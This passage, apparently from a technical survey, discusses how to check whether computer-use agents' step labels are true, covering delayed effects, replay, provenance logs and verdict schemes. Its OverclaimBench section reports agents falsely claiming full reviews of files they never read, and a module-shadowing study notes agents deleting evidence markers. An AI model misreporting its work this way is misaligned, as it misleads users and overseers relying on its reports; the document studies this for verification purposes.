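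In *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the late information comes from other agents. A main agent hands out parts of a task and keeps working while the results come in. In one case, the details of an invoice arrive after the main agent has checked the folder and the summary table, so it has to go back and correct them. Nine agents completed an average of 26.0 percent of tasks when results arrived one at a time, and 29.7 percent when all the results arrived together at the end. All nine did worse with separate arrivals, but by only 1 to 6 points, and the other agents' work also varied between the two sets of runs.

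In one of the failures, the main agent gave its final answer while another agent was still holding plans the task required. Ending the run cancelled that agent, so the plans never arrived. The last step in a log like this can be labeled as completing the task while work is still outstanding, so a checker should look for jobs that started but never returned a result.

### Verdicts that have to change

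In the invoice run, the evidence about the email might develop as follows.

| Time | Evidence | Verdict on "Emailed the invoice to the accountant" |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06:01 | The page displays "Message sent" and an "Undo" link | Undetermined |
| 10:06:40 | The undo window has closed and the message is in the Sent folder | Undetermined, though the provider has accepted the message |
| 10:21:00 | A bounce notice says that the accountant's server refused the message | Contradicted |

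A checker that stopped at 10:06:40 and returned "supported" would have to withdraw its verdict fifteen minutes later. Each verdict should therefore include the time of the last observation and, if any effects are still outstanding, the time of the next observation. Some tools already have a separate status for such cases. *EchoPath* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses "pending".

Runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks running systems against formal rules, uses a strict rule to avoid withdrawing verdicts. A monitor returns "true" or "false" only if no possible continuation of the record could change the answer, and otherwise the result is inconclusive. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that "true" and "false" verdicts are permanent. Under this rule, a monitor can settle "the provider accepted the message" within seconds, but "the message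 did not bounce" stays inconclusive as long as a bounce could still arrive.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a way to divide the inconclusive cases in two. A monitor returns "presumably true" if nothing has gone wrong so far, and "presumably false" if a required event has not happened so far. These would be useful notes beside "undetermined", but "presumably false" can mislead, because with $p = 0.95$ and $F = 0.90$, an effect that hasn't appeared yet probably still will.

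Later evidence should change a verdict only if it bears on whether the effect occurred. If the user clicks "Undo" within the undo window, the message never leaves the provider, so a label saying it was sent was never true. But "Saved the March invoice to Documents" still describes the step correctly even if the user deletes the invoice the next day. A checker can report separately that someone has since undone the effect.

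### Effects with no deadline

Some claims can't be settled by any finite record. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a rule that every request is eventually granted. Any finite record can continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it, so a monitor that gives a verdict only when it is certain will always return "inconclusive". A claim about one request, such as that a shop will eventually pay a refund, is slightly easier to check because the record can confirm the payment. But if the refund hasn't been paid yet, no amount of waiting can prove that it never will be.

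The usual remedy is to add a deadline to the claim. "The shop will refund the customer" becomes "the refund reaches the account within ten working days", which can be checked against a bank statement once those days have passed. Where possible, the deadline should come from the shop's terms or from past refunds. If the checker has to invent a deadline and the refund misses it, the original claim may still be true, so the checker should tell the user only that there was "No refund by 14 April".

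After the step "Turned off automatic renewal", a checker can read the setting back the same day, then look for a charge on the renewal date, which may be a year away. The log may no longer exist by then, so someone would have to store the label, the postcondition and the date of the second check elsewhere.

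## Replay and the question of what caused a change

A state diff shows that something changed between two moments, but not what changed it. A new invoice-march.pdf in Documents could have come from the agent's click on "Save", autosave, a sync client, a colleague with access to the folder, or an export that the agent started several steps earlier. Attribution means showing that the labelled step caused the change.

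### When autosave gets there first

Suppose the invoicing program writes the PDF automatically once someone enters a file name. The agent types the name at 10:04:01, the program writes the file at 10:04:02, and the agent clicks "Save" at 10:04:03. Snapshots from 10:04:00 and 10:04:05 differ only by the expected file, although the click added nothing.

Whether "Saved the invoice" is true then depends on which actions the label covers. In the invoice run, it covers both the typing and the click. The typing triggered the autosave, so the step as a whole did save the invoice. If the label covered only the click, it would be false on a strict reading. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defends such a reading in *The Logic of Action*, where what a person can do on an occasion depends on what would happen if the person didn't act. If a window would stay closed anyway, someone can open it but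 can't be said to keep it closed.

The cause of a change can matter, even though everyday usage is looser and a user who only wants the file won't care which action produced it. Suppose the program exports every new invoice at 10:04:02 whatever the agent does. The label then wrongly attributes the export to the agent, and a user who trusts it and turns off the automatic export could be missing an invoice next month. A checker should report that the file exists and that it existed before the click.

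A different problem arises if the click writes the file first, at 10:04:02, and the autosave would have written it a second later. Most people would say that the click saved the invoice, yet the file would have existed by 10:04:05 without it. Philosophers call this preemption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how David Lewis's 1973 theory handled such cases led him to propose a fairly radical revision in 2000. A checker can often rely on the time of the write, because the click made the file appear a second earlier.

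### Playback and replay

Playback shows the recorded screens again without executing anything, so it is safe, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had not clicked. Replay executes the recorded actions again from a restored state, so it can produce new evidence.

A checker should replay the recorded actions rather than ask the agent to decide again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing agents' failures to particular steps, points out that when an agent redoes one step, it also makes every later random choice again, so a different ending may come from those choices. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted recorded runs partway through and let the agents continue on their own. They kept a failed run only if at most 20 percent of its restarts succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80 percent did. Of 143 runs, 40 did not meet these limits.

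### Running with the step and without it

The comparison that best supports a causal claim has three parts:

1. Restore the first snapshot, execute the step, wait a fixed time and record the diff, $D_{\text{with}}$.
2. Restore the same snapshot, leave the step out, wait until the same moment and record the diff, $D_{\text{without}}$.
3. Remove from the first diff every change that is also in the second:

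$$D_{\text{step}} = D_{\text{with}} \setminus D_{\text{without}}.$$

In the invented example below, each run lasts 30 seconds and the step is the export of the March invoice.

| Change | With the step | Without the step | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-march.pdf created | Yes | No | The step caused it |
| Invoice 205 marked "exported" | Yes | No | The step caused it |
| budget.xlsx updated by the sync client | Yes | Yes | It would have happened anyway |
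| Reminder created: "Invoice 205 is still a draft" | No | Yes | The step prevented it |

The subtraction misses the last row, so a checker should also subtract in the other direction. It should compare contents as well as names, because both runs might create a file called report.txt with different text.

In the autosave case, the result depends on what the checker leaves out of the replay. If it leaves out only the click, the file still appears, so the subtraction shows no difference. Leaving out the whole step also removes the file name that triggers the autosave, so the file does not appear and the checker attributes it to the step.

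Researchers use the same idea to find out which events in a run mattered. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing]),$$

where $U$ scores the run $\tau$ and the second term is the score after deleting event $e_i$ and running the rest again. A single score is less useful for checking labels, since it doesn't show which file changed.

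One run with the step and one without it are seldom enough. If two runs with the step differ from each other, chance could also explain a difference between a run with it and a run without it. Canale and Soulis therefore compare averages. To test a proposed correction to a failed run, they restore the state before the chosen step, substitute the corrected action and let the agent continue, repeating this five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's. Without the placebo, the correction's measured effect would include cases in which the agent would have recovered anyway.

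*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that branching from a saved state does not by itself prove what caused a difference between runs, and that a study must also state its controls, repeats and possible confounders. On a laptop, the most likely confounder is background activity that occurred during only one of the two runs.

### What breaks replay

| Source of trouble | Example | Partial remedy |
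|---|---|---|
| Clock | "Export last month's invoice" selects April's invoice when replayed in May | Set the clock back, though secure websites may then refuse to connect |
| Randomness | A program retries at random intervals | Restore the random number generator as well |
| Network content | A price list has changed since the run | Supply a recorded copy of the page |
| Layout | An update has moved the "Save" button | Find the button by its appearance |
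| Login | The session has expired, so the click lands on a login page | Log in again, which adds actions the original run lacked |
| Remote state | The mail provider already has the message | Usually none on the user's side |

Randomness can make a replay diverge from the original run even when the snapshot appears to have been restored perfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested 24 saved states of a simulation in which tools sometimes fail at random. The actions were scripted, so no model added variation. The restored states had the same hashes as the originals, but the replays diverged in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time.

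A program normally draws its random numbers from a fixed sequence. The snapshots did not record the program's position in that sequence, so the replays did not all match at first. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position, all 24 replays matched.

Five copies restored from the same snapshot had agreed in every state, so comparing replays with each other would not have revealed the fault. The final scores had not differed either. A checker should therefore compare the run that includes the step with the original recording before relying on any subtraction. Snapshots can also miss other hidden details that matter. In the physics puzzles of *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), success often requires two objects to stay in contact for some time, so a snapshot has to include how long they have been touching.

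Ordinary desktop software is less predictable than a simulation. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected successful runs by five agents on Linux and Windows test machines, then replayed each run's actions three times, waiting ten seconds after every action for the screen to settle. Only 64.4 percent of their test cases came from runs that succeeded in all three replays. This implies that a single replay succeeded between 64 and 86 percent of the time, depending on how concentrated the failures were in particular runs. These machines were isolated and easy to reset, so replay on a user's laptop would probably fail more often.

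### Can an agent put the computer back?

When no snapshot is available, an agent might try to undo its own actions. Bang and colleagues tested this on the runs that had replayed reliably. They had an agent take one or more wrong actions partway through a run, then checked whether it could return to the earlier state.

They count a restore as successful if the same next actions lead to the same results, a definition that is useful for any restored state. A matching screenshot is not enough. In practice, they replayed the rest of the original run and required the task's own checker to pass and the recovered screen to be almost identical to the original.

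Agents seldom returned to an earlier state unprompted. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued with its task, it was in the earlier state after at most two steps in 27 percent of the Linux cases, and after at most ten steps in 6 percent. EvoCUA-32B, which was trained specifically for computer use, averaged below 1 percent. Explicitly telling the models to return raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Newer models may do better, but a checker should not treat an agent's attempt to undo its work as equivalent to restoring a snapshot.

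The two parts of the test often disagreed. In a sample of these cases, human judges agreed with the screenshot comparison 61.2 percent of the time and with the replay 38.8 percent. The combined test, which requires both parts to pass, agreed with people 81.2 percent of the time. Replay can pass a wrong state if later actions overwrite the difference, for example by reopening the right file. Measuring the two parts against these judgments somewhat favors screenshots, because the judges were instructed to treat visual similarity as the primary signal.

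### Replaying clicks on a changed screen

*EchoPath*, published in September 2026, uses replay to save time on repeated tasks. An agent first completes a task normally. If the result passes an external check, the system drops about 30 percent of the actions as unnecessary and stores the rest with small images of each button the agent clicked. On a later run, it searches the current screen for each image and clicks where it finds a match. It rejects a match if the resemblance is weak or if another place on the screen fits almost as well.

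The main test covered 159 stored tasks of 2 to 29 actions each. The researchers deliberately changed the screen resolution for the second run, so the old coordinates would have missed their targets. With GPT-5.5, 91.2 percent of the replays completed the task, and they used a median of 20,370 tokens (units of text the model processes) and 127.5 seconds. A system that gave the model the old run as guidance completed 91.8 percent, but used 586,386 tokens and 315.7 seconds.

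This is good evidence that clicks can still work after a change of resolution, but the success rate applies only to tasks that had already succeeded once. A model could also take over when image matching failed, so some of the successes were not exact replays. Rearranged toolbars, other languages and near-identical buttons remain difficult.

Starting a replay from the wrong screen is a bigger risk for a checker. In a separate test, the system's check of the starting screen accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens, but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones, most of which were meant to come from a different application. If a replay starts in the wrong place and produces no file, the missing file is not evidence of what the original step did.

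*EchoPath* also has a model compare the screens before and after an action with the expected outcome. It returns one of four results.

| Result | Meaning | Closest verdict on a label |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The expected outcome is visible, or other evidence, such as a completed download, proves it | Supported, if the screen can show the claimed effect |
| Progressed | The outcome is not fully visible, but the screen has moved toward it, as when a save dialog opens | Undetermined |
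| Pending | The operation is still settling and nothing is clearly blocking it | Undetermined |
| Blocked | The screen is unchanged, the wrong window is in the way, or there is an error | Contradicted only if the evidence shows that the action failed |

None of the four results indicates what caused a change. If autosave had written the invoice before the click, the model could correctly return "succeeded" based on the saved file, even though the click hadn't saved it.

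### Payments, emails and stand-in services

Replaying a payment can charge the customer again, and replaying "Send" can send the accountant a second copy of the invoice. An idempotency key may prevent the duplicate, but the replay then provides no new evidence about the effect. Running the restored machine without the step can also be dangerous, because its mail program may send messages that were waiting in the outbox and its sync client may upload old files over newer ones. The checker should therefore disconnect the machine from live services before either kind of run.

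Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by using a simulated shop, where refunds, cancellations and emails exist only in the simulation. Before each test, the software confirms that replaying the earlier actions reproduces every observation byte for byte.

For real software, a checker can use a stub, a stand-in that accepts requests and returns prepared or recorded responses. If the stub receives one message to accounts@hartley.example with the right attachment when the replay includes the click on "Send", and no message when the replay omits it, that is strong evidence that the click produces the request. The replay also shows what the mail program does locally after a success reply, such as moving the draft to Sent.

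The stub can't show whether the real provider accepted the message. If the checker programs it to return "success" and the page then displays "Message sent", this only confirms that the page reacts to that reply. Evidence of acceptance must come from the original response or the provider's records. A recorded response may also fail to match the new request, because many requests include a new timestamp or security token.

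### Logs that name the process

A provenance log records which process (a running program) made each change. It requires no second run, so it is safe for payments and emails, but someone has to turn it on before the step.

Wong and Chen (2026) explain in *ExecWeave* that ordinary file notifications report that a file changed without identifying the process responsible. On Linux, their system can instead trace system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, to connect a file to the process that opened it for writing. Its more portable method checks the list of running processes at intervals and can miss short ones. A process that lasted about 16 milliseconds appeared in 18 of 30 trials when the system checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it checked every 500. This method also made the test programs take 62 to 409 percent longer.

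*ExecWeave* links a process to the agent's command only if exactly one observed process fits, and otherwise leaves the link blank. This avoids guessing between visible candidates, but if the system missed the true process and one similar process fits, *ExecWeave* will link the wrong one.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) records events inside the Linux kernel, with 0.2 to 3.5 percent overhead on the paper's own test programs. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on by fixed rules. Child processes inherit the mark, a marked process marks any file it successfully writes to, and a process that reads a marked file becomes marked too. A file keeps its mark when it is renamed, so the log can follow a file that a script creates under a temporary name and later renames.

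These marks cover too much by design. If a backup program reads the agent's invoice and then writes an unrelated archive, the archive is marked too. The direct record of which process wrote the file is better evidence of what caused the change than the mark is.

Such a record would settle the sync client case, because the sync client and the invoicing program are different processes, but not the autosave case, because the invoicing program writes the file whether the click or autosave triggers it. The invoicing program was probably running before the agent clicked, so it may not descend from the agent's process. The checker would have to compare the exact times of the write and the click, or replay the step without the click.

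Local logs also record only what happens on the local machine. If a colleague edits a shared spreadsheet on a server, the user's computer may record only that the browser received new data. The service's version history can show which account made the edit, and so whether it was the colleague's, but it can't distinguish the agent's edits from the user's when both use the same account.

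## Claims that leave no change behind

Some true labels describe steps that leave no change behind, so a diff can't show them however much the snapshots cover. Suppose a user asks an agent to search a folder of 40 supplier contracts for automatic renewal clauses, and the log contains three labels.

| Step label | Kind of claim | State diff if the label is true | State diff if the label is false |
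|---|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed all 40 contracts" | Reading | Empty | Empty |
| "Left the original contracts untouched" | Negative | Empty | Usually lists an edited contract |
| "Shared the folder with a conversion service, then stopped sharing it" | Reversed change | Empty | Empty if the agent never shared the folder |

The first label, which concerns reading a contract, is the hardest to test. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) described a planner for a program that issued Unix commands. They separated causal effects, which change the world, from observational effects, which change only the program's information about the world. Reading a contract has an observational effect, so the evidence for it has to come from a record of what the agent received.

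### Changes made and then reversed

Net change is the difference between a value in the first snapshot and in the second. An event record lists every change between the snapshots and when it happened. If the agent makes the contracts folder public at 10:02 and private again at 10:05, the net change between snapshots taken at 10:00 and 10:06 is zero, but the event record has two entries. Anyone with the link could have downloaded the contracts during those three minutes.

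If two snapshots show the same value, that value either never changed between them or changed at least twice. Snapshots every minute would have caught the public folder, but could still miss a setting that the agent changed and restored within ten seconds.

Microsoft's *Work with Change Data* describes two database queries. One returns every change in an interval, in order, and the other returns one net change for each modified row. If an agent altered a row and then restored it, the second query would presumably still return the row, with its old value, because the row was modified. A diff of snapshots taken before and after the two changes would leave the row out. A checker needs the first query to find the value the row held in between.

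*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with coding agents that shows how a final state can hide an earlier event. The researchers, a different group from the one behind FaithDetector, put a Python file in each agent's workspace and gave it the same name as a standard library module, so that ordinary code could load it by accident. When the file ran, it wrote a marker file to the disk. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that was created, changed, moved or deleted.

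The planted file ran in 62 of 90 trials. By the end of 10 of those, the agent had deleted (6 trials) or overwritten (4 trials) the marker showing that the code had run, so the monitor's history still showed the run but the final workspace did not. In one trial where the planted code never ran, the agent wrote its own report to the marker's location, leaving a file that could be mistaken for the marker.

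The researchers had designed the code to leave a trace and knew where to look for it. If the code had only read files, their monitor would have had nothing to record.

### When an absence supports a negative claim

The label "Left the original contracts untouched" can mean that the contracts are the same as before, or that nobody altered them at any point. Matching content hashes from before and after for all 40 files support the first meaning. Checking the second requires an event record, though most users probably care only about the first.

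Both checks rely on the inference that if the record lists no change, there was none. This is an example of the closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded as true is false. The assumption is reasonable for a railway timetable, which lists every train, but it fails for an address book, because a person can exist without being in it.

Golden and colleagues' planner applied the rule only where it had grounds to. It kept one list of facts and a second list of the areas in which those facts were complete. For example, the Unix command "ls -a" lists every file in a folder, including hidden ones, so after running it the planner could treat its knowledge of the folder's contents as complete. To decide whether a statement was true, the planner worked through three steps:

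1. If the statement was in the list of facts, it returned the recorded answer.
2. If the statement was missing but fell within a complete area, it returned "false".
3. Otherwise, it returned "unknown".

A label checker can take a missing change in a diff as proof of no net change only if the snapshots are complete. A plain "ls" listing, for example, leaves out hidden files, so it can't support a claim about everything in the folder.

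Complete knowledge can also go out of date. If a colleague adds another contract at 10:04, a listing from 10:00 no longer identifies every contract in the folder. The label "Reviewed all 40 contracts" may still be true, but the folder now holds 41, and the user asked for all of them. Golden and colleagues assumed that no hidden outside events would invalidate the planner's information, but their working program relaxed this assumption by giving that information expiry times.

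A log can have gaps as well. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a company's policy requires a recorded approval for every external email with an attachment. For one email, no surviving record contains an approval, but the company has lost the approval server's log for that hour. Reporting a violation would be an error, because the approval may have existed.

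### Why "changed nothing else" needs wider coverage

A claim about one file needs a snapshot of only that file. A claim that nothing else changed needs a snapshot of everything else.

| Step label | What the snapshots must cover |
|---|---|
| "Corrected the total in budget.xlsx" | That file |
| "Changed nothing else in the workbook" | Every sheet, including hidden ones |
| "Changed nothing else in the folder" | Every file in the folder, including hidden ones |
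| "Changed nothing else" | The whole environment state, including remote records |

Let $x$ be the item the agent was supposed to change and $W$ the area the claim is about. "Changed nothing else" then means

$$\text{after}(y) = \text{before}(y) \quad \text{for every } y \in W \setminus \{x\}.$$

If any such $y$ lies outside the observation boundary, the checker can't return "supported". Zhao proves a similar result for claims that every action followed a policy. No sound rule can support such a claim if a violation could occur without altering any independent record.

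One exception is enough to contradict such a claim. A checker that covers only Documents can therefore refute "Changed nothing else" by finding one other file that the agent edited there, but it can never confirm the label. Changes made by the user or a background program don't count as exceptions.

Nobody can snapshot the whole environment state, so the last label in the table is effectively untestable as written. A checker can replace it with a narrower claim, such as "Changed nothing else in Documents". If the operating system's permissions let the agent's process write only to one folder, the checker doesn't need to look for direct edits by that process elsewhere on the disk. The agent might still cause changes elsewhere through another program or an online service.

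### OverclaimBench

Claims of reading become testable when something other than the agent records what the agent received. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used such records to build OverclaimBench, a test of whether agents report accurately how much they have read. They ran twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and four models with publicly available weights. The five tasks each involved reviewing between 100 and 519 files:

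- a security audit of a billing service;
- a review of an infrastructure configuration;
- a decision on whether to release a payments service;
- a check of 240 mathematical proofs;
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog.

For each file, the researchers identified the lines that appeared in no other file. A file counted as "touched" if a tool returned at least one of these lines to the agent or one of its subagents. Naming the file in a command did not count. This step needed no model. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final report with the list of files it had and hadn't touched.

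Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection of files.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
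| Left files untouched but claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The review was incomplete in 67.9 percent of runs, and the report was misleading in 80.4 percent of those, either by falsely claiming a full review or by omitting that the review was incomplete. Even if all 366 complete runs ended with a claim of full review, 409 of the 775 such claims (53 percent) would have been false, so in these tasks the claim was weak evidence that everything had been read.

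Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. A false claim does harm because it gives the user no reason to check the work again. It didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted to gaps missed defects even more often, though many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to find.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. A harder case is GPT-5.6-terra's statement that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. The statement was true, but the contents of 85 modules never reached the model. A checker has to test the literal claim in such a label and also warn the user about what the label seems to imply.

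In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to share the reading with subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9 to 97.3 percent. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that was misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. An access record has to include the subagents' reads, or true claims by an agent that delegated the work will look false.

The rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may report what they have read more accurately.

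### Opened, received and understood

"Reviewed all 40 contracts" implies at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A program opened every file | An operating system log of file reads |
| The text reached the model | The output of the agent's tools, or its screenshots |
| The model checked the text properly | The quality of its findings |

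A snapshot may contain a trace of a file being opened, because many filesystems store the time of each file's last access. But backup and search programs can also change this time by opening files, and Linux by default updates it only about once a day unless the file has changed. Checkers also often discard access times as noise.

Cui and colleagues built a kernel log to trace the origin of changes. It also records successful file reads, so it is better evidence that a particular program opened a file, but it can't show that the model received the text. GPT-5.6-terra's compiler must have read all 221 modules, so a log of file reads alone would have made the review look complete. Cui and colleagues compare their system with AgentSight, which also captures the decrypted traffic between an agent and its model. This traffic should include the text the model was given.

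The gap between loading a document and seeing its contents is wider for an agent that works through screenshots. A PDF viewer may load a 30-page contract but display only the first page, so a checker has to check the screenshots to see which pages appeared.

OverclaimBench's measure is lenient because it counts a file as touched if the run read even one line of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines. Touching a file is therefore only weak evidence for a claim of full review, though an untouched file is strong evidence against it.

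Agents can also miss a defect in text they have received. Agents that had received every line needed to identify a planted defect reported it 83.2 percent of the time. To study this, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The researchers suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have recalled a familiar proof instead of checking the one it was given.

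When part of the evidence had not reached the agent, it reported the defect only 1.8 percent of the time. The contrast suggests a practical test, which is to add a dummy contract with a known error. Suppose the checker starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent did or didn't read the relevant lines. If the agent reports the error, the chance that it read them rises to

$$\frac{0.832}{0.832 + 0.018} \approx 98\%.$$

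If it misses the error, the chance falls to $0.168/(0.168 + 0.982)$, or about 15 percent. These figures use rates from a different kind of document, and the result applies to one contract, not to the other 40.

A gentler method is to have the agent list the notice period in each contract, then compare the list with the files. This tests part of the claim that the agent read the contracts, although the agent could have found each notice period with a text search and read nothing else.

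### The costs of access logs

A list of the 40 contracts an agent opened takes up almost no space. A full log of file reads is much longer, because programs also open fonts, settings and libraries whenever they start. Recording the text itself takes even more space. The proof task's files came to about 381,000 tokens, so a run that read everything once would need roughly 1.5 megabytes of plain text. That is manageable, but screenshots of the same pages would take up far more.

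Privacy is the more serious problem. A log of everything the agent read is a second copy of the contracts, possibly with looser access rules, and it may remain after the user deletes the originals. File names alone can reveal that someone was dismissed or is ill. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that agents log selectively and that operators control who can see the logs. It also warns that most agents keep their logs in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

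Signing a log can't reveal a missing entry. Zhao cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. Linking the entries with hashes, a common way to detect tampering, exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed to reach a verdict, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. For the contracts, those fields could be each file's content hash, which pages the agent received, and the time. A checker with access to the originals could then confirm which pages the agent received without storing a second copy of their text. If someone later edits or deletes a contract, the hash will no longer match any file, and the checker will need a backup to see what those pages said.

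## Reaching a verdict from incomplete evidence

A checker must turn its snapshots, service replies and logs into a verdict on each label. The glossary in *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, lists three possible verdicts on a test: "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". For step labels, the equivalents are "supported", "contradicted" and "undetermined". A label is supported if the evidence shows that every part of the claimed effect occurred, and contradicted if the evidence shows that at least one part did not. Otherwise it is undetermined, for example because evidence is missing, ambiguous or collected too early.

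Most labels make several claims, so the checker needs a rule for combining its verdicts on them. A label is contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, supported if all of them are supported, and undetermined otherwise. For example, "Saved the March invoice to Documents" stays undetermined if invoice-march.pdf is in Documents but the checker can't open it to compare the total.

*FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking the claims of financial agents, combines its results in this way, with the useful restriction that only an authoritative, deterministic check can reject a claim. If a less reliable check fails, for example because a trained model judges that a document doesn't support the claim, the system abstains.

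### What goes wrong with two verdicts

*When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of phones and payment terminals at Ant Group. In one round, all four payment calls returned successfully, but order queries then showed that two orders had gone through and two were still waiting for the buyer to pay. A checker limited to yes and no has to record a waiting order as paid or as failed, and both are wrong. A shop may ship goods it never gets money for if the order is recorded as paid, and the buyer may pay twice if it is recorded as failed.

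In another of their cases, a test required a QR code to be visible in the final screenshot. The software confirmed only that "screenshot succeeded" and gave the status PASS without checking for the QR code. The image showed a menu with no QR code. The record included a flag for human review, but anyone who read only the status would have missed it.

Forcing a verdict is sometimes reasonable. For example, someone selecting successful runs as training data loses little by discarding the doubtful ones. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) counts a criterion as "unmet" if the verifier can't settle it within its budget, but also marks that evidence was missing. A user who sees "not sent" beside an email needs that marker, because the natural response is to send the email again, and the first one may have gone out.

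Some systems use more than three verdicts. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses five: refuted, unverified, partial, supported and verified. It separates evidence in the record of the run from evidence in the files and programs the run left behind. An outcome that rests only on the record stays "unverified", and a refutation needs conclusive evidence. In a test on 36 sets of five attempts at terminal tasks, this method ranked a successful attempt first in 30 sets, while a judge that assigned scores with the same model did so in 24. The comparison favours the five verdicts somewhat, because a tie for first place counted as correct if any of the tied attempts had succeeded. For step labels, three verdicts and a note on what is missing are probably easier to read.

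### Exact, diverged and indeterminate

EffectMatch is the system that Zhang and colleagues presented in *Beyond Approved Actions* in September 2026. It compares two lists. $A$ contains the changes that an application approved before the run, and $E$ contains the changes that the run made. $E$ is complete if the evidence covers every change the run made within a declared boundary and attributes each one to that run. The three possible outcomes are:

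- *exact*, if $E$ is complete and $E = A$;
- *diverged*, if $E$ is complete and $E \neq A$;
- *indeterminate*, if nobody has established that $E$ is complete.

Both lists keep repeated entries, so charging a card twice doesn't match an approval to charge it once.

In the invoice 4711 example, $A$ has one entry, the change of status from "pending" to "paid". The trigger, an automatic database rule, adds a notification, which gives $E$ a second entry, so the outcome is diverged. If it were unclear whether the observer had captured the trigger's writes, the outcome would be indeterminate, even if the approved change were the only one recorded.

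These outcomes don't by themselves show whether a label is true. "Marked invoice 4711 as paid" would be true of a diverged run that left both the invoice update and the notification in place. But EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo, and compares the lists before making anything permanent. When it finds the notification, it undoes both writes. The invoice is therefore still pending and the label is false, even though the command had already returned success.

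A label checker can also contradict a claim on less evidence than EffectMatch needs to declare a divergence. One reliable reading showing invoice 4711 still pending just after the step is enough, whatever else the database contains.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, running each three times. They compared it with direct execution and with a common safeguard that discards all changes if any tool returns an error.

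| | Direct execution | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved, of 618 | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved when a write was left out | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved when a write was duplicated | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The safeguard threw away 21 correct results because the agent had hit an error and recovered from it. It also missed every harmful duplicate, since a duplicated write usually returns no error.

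This test compared results with the saved result of an earlier clean run. For 12 other cases, the researchers wrote the approved outcome themselves from the request, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch rejected the wrong results in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

Comparing a correct list of approved changes with a complete list of actual ones is nearly mechanical, which makes perfect scores less surprising. The hard part is obtaining the lists, and EffectMatch relies on a tightly controlled boundary to do this. In its main database setup, it examines every route by which the command could write or send anything, and runs the command only if each route is either observed or blocked. It also locks the relevant tables until it has finished, so nobody else can change them. This level of control isn't available on a user's laptop or in a webmail account.

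A smaller test on GitHub comes closer to ordinary use. After changing an issue, the software read back five fields, including the title and labels. It detected an altered title in all 40 trials, but couldn't show who had altered it. When the researchers made this readback unavailable, the software withheld approval in all 40.

Even good judgement about an action before it runs can't replace observing what it changed. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of runs with identical-looking requests, where one run in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only the request, allowed 8 of the clean runs and therefore also allowed their 8 harmful counterparts. Comparing the actual changes distinguished the clean run from the harmful one in all 38 pairs.

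### Confirming with one read, refuting with two

VeriCUA, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, works without a list of approved changes. Sun and colleagues published it in October 2026. After an agent finishes a task, a model inspects the machine and reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. It looks at the applications and their storage, then lists the requirements in the user's instruction and marks which ones are mandatory.
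2. For each mandatory requirement it writes read-only checks, if possible two that look in different places.
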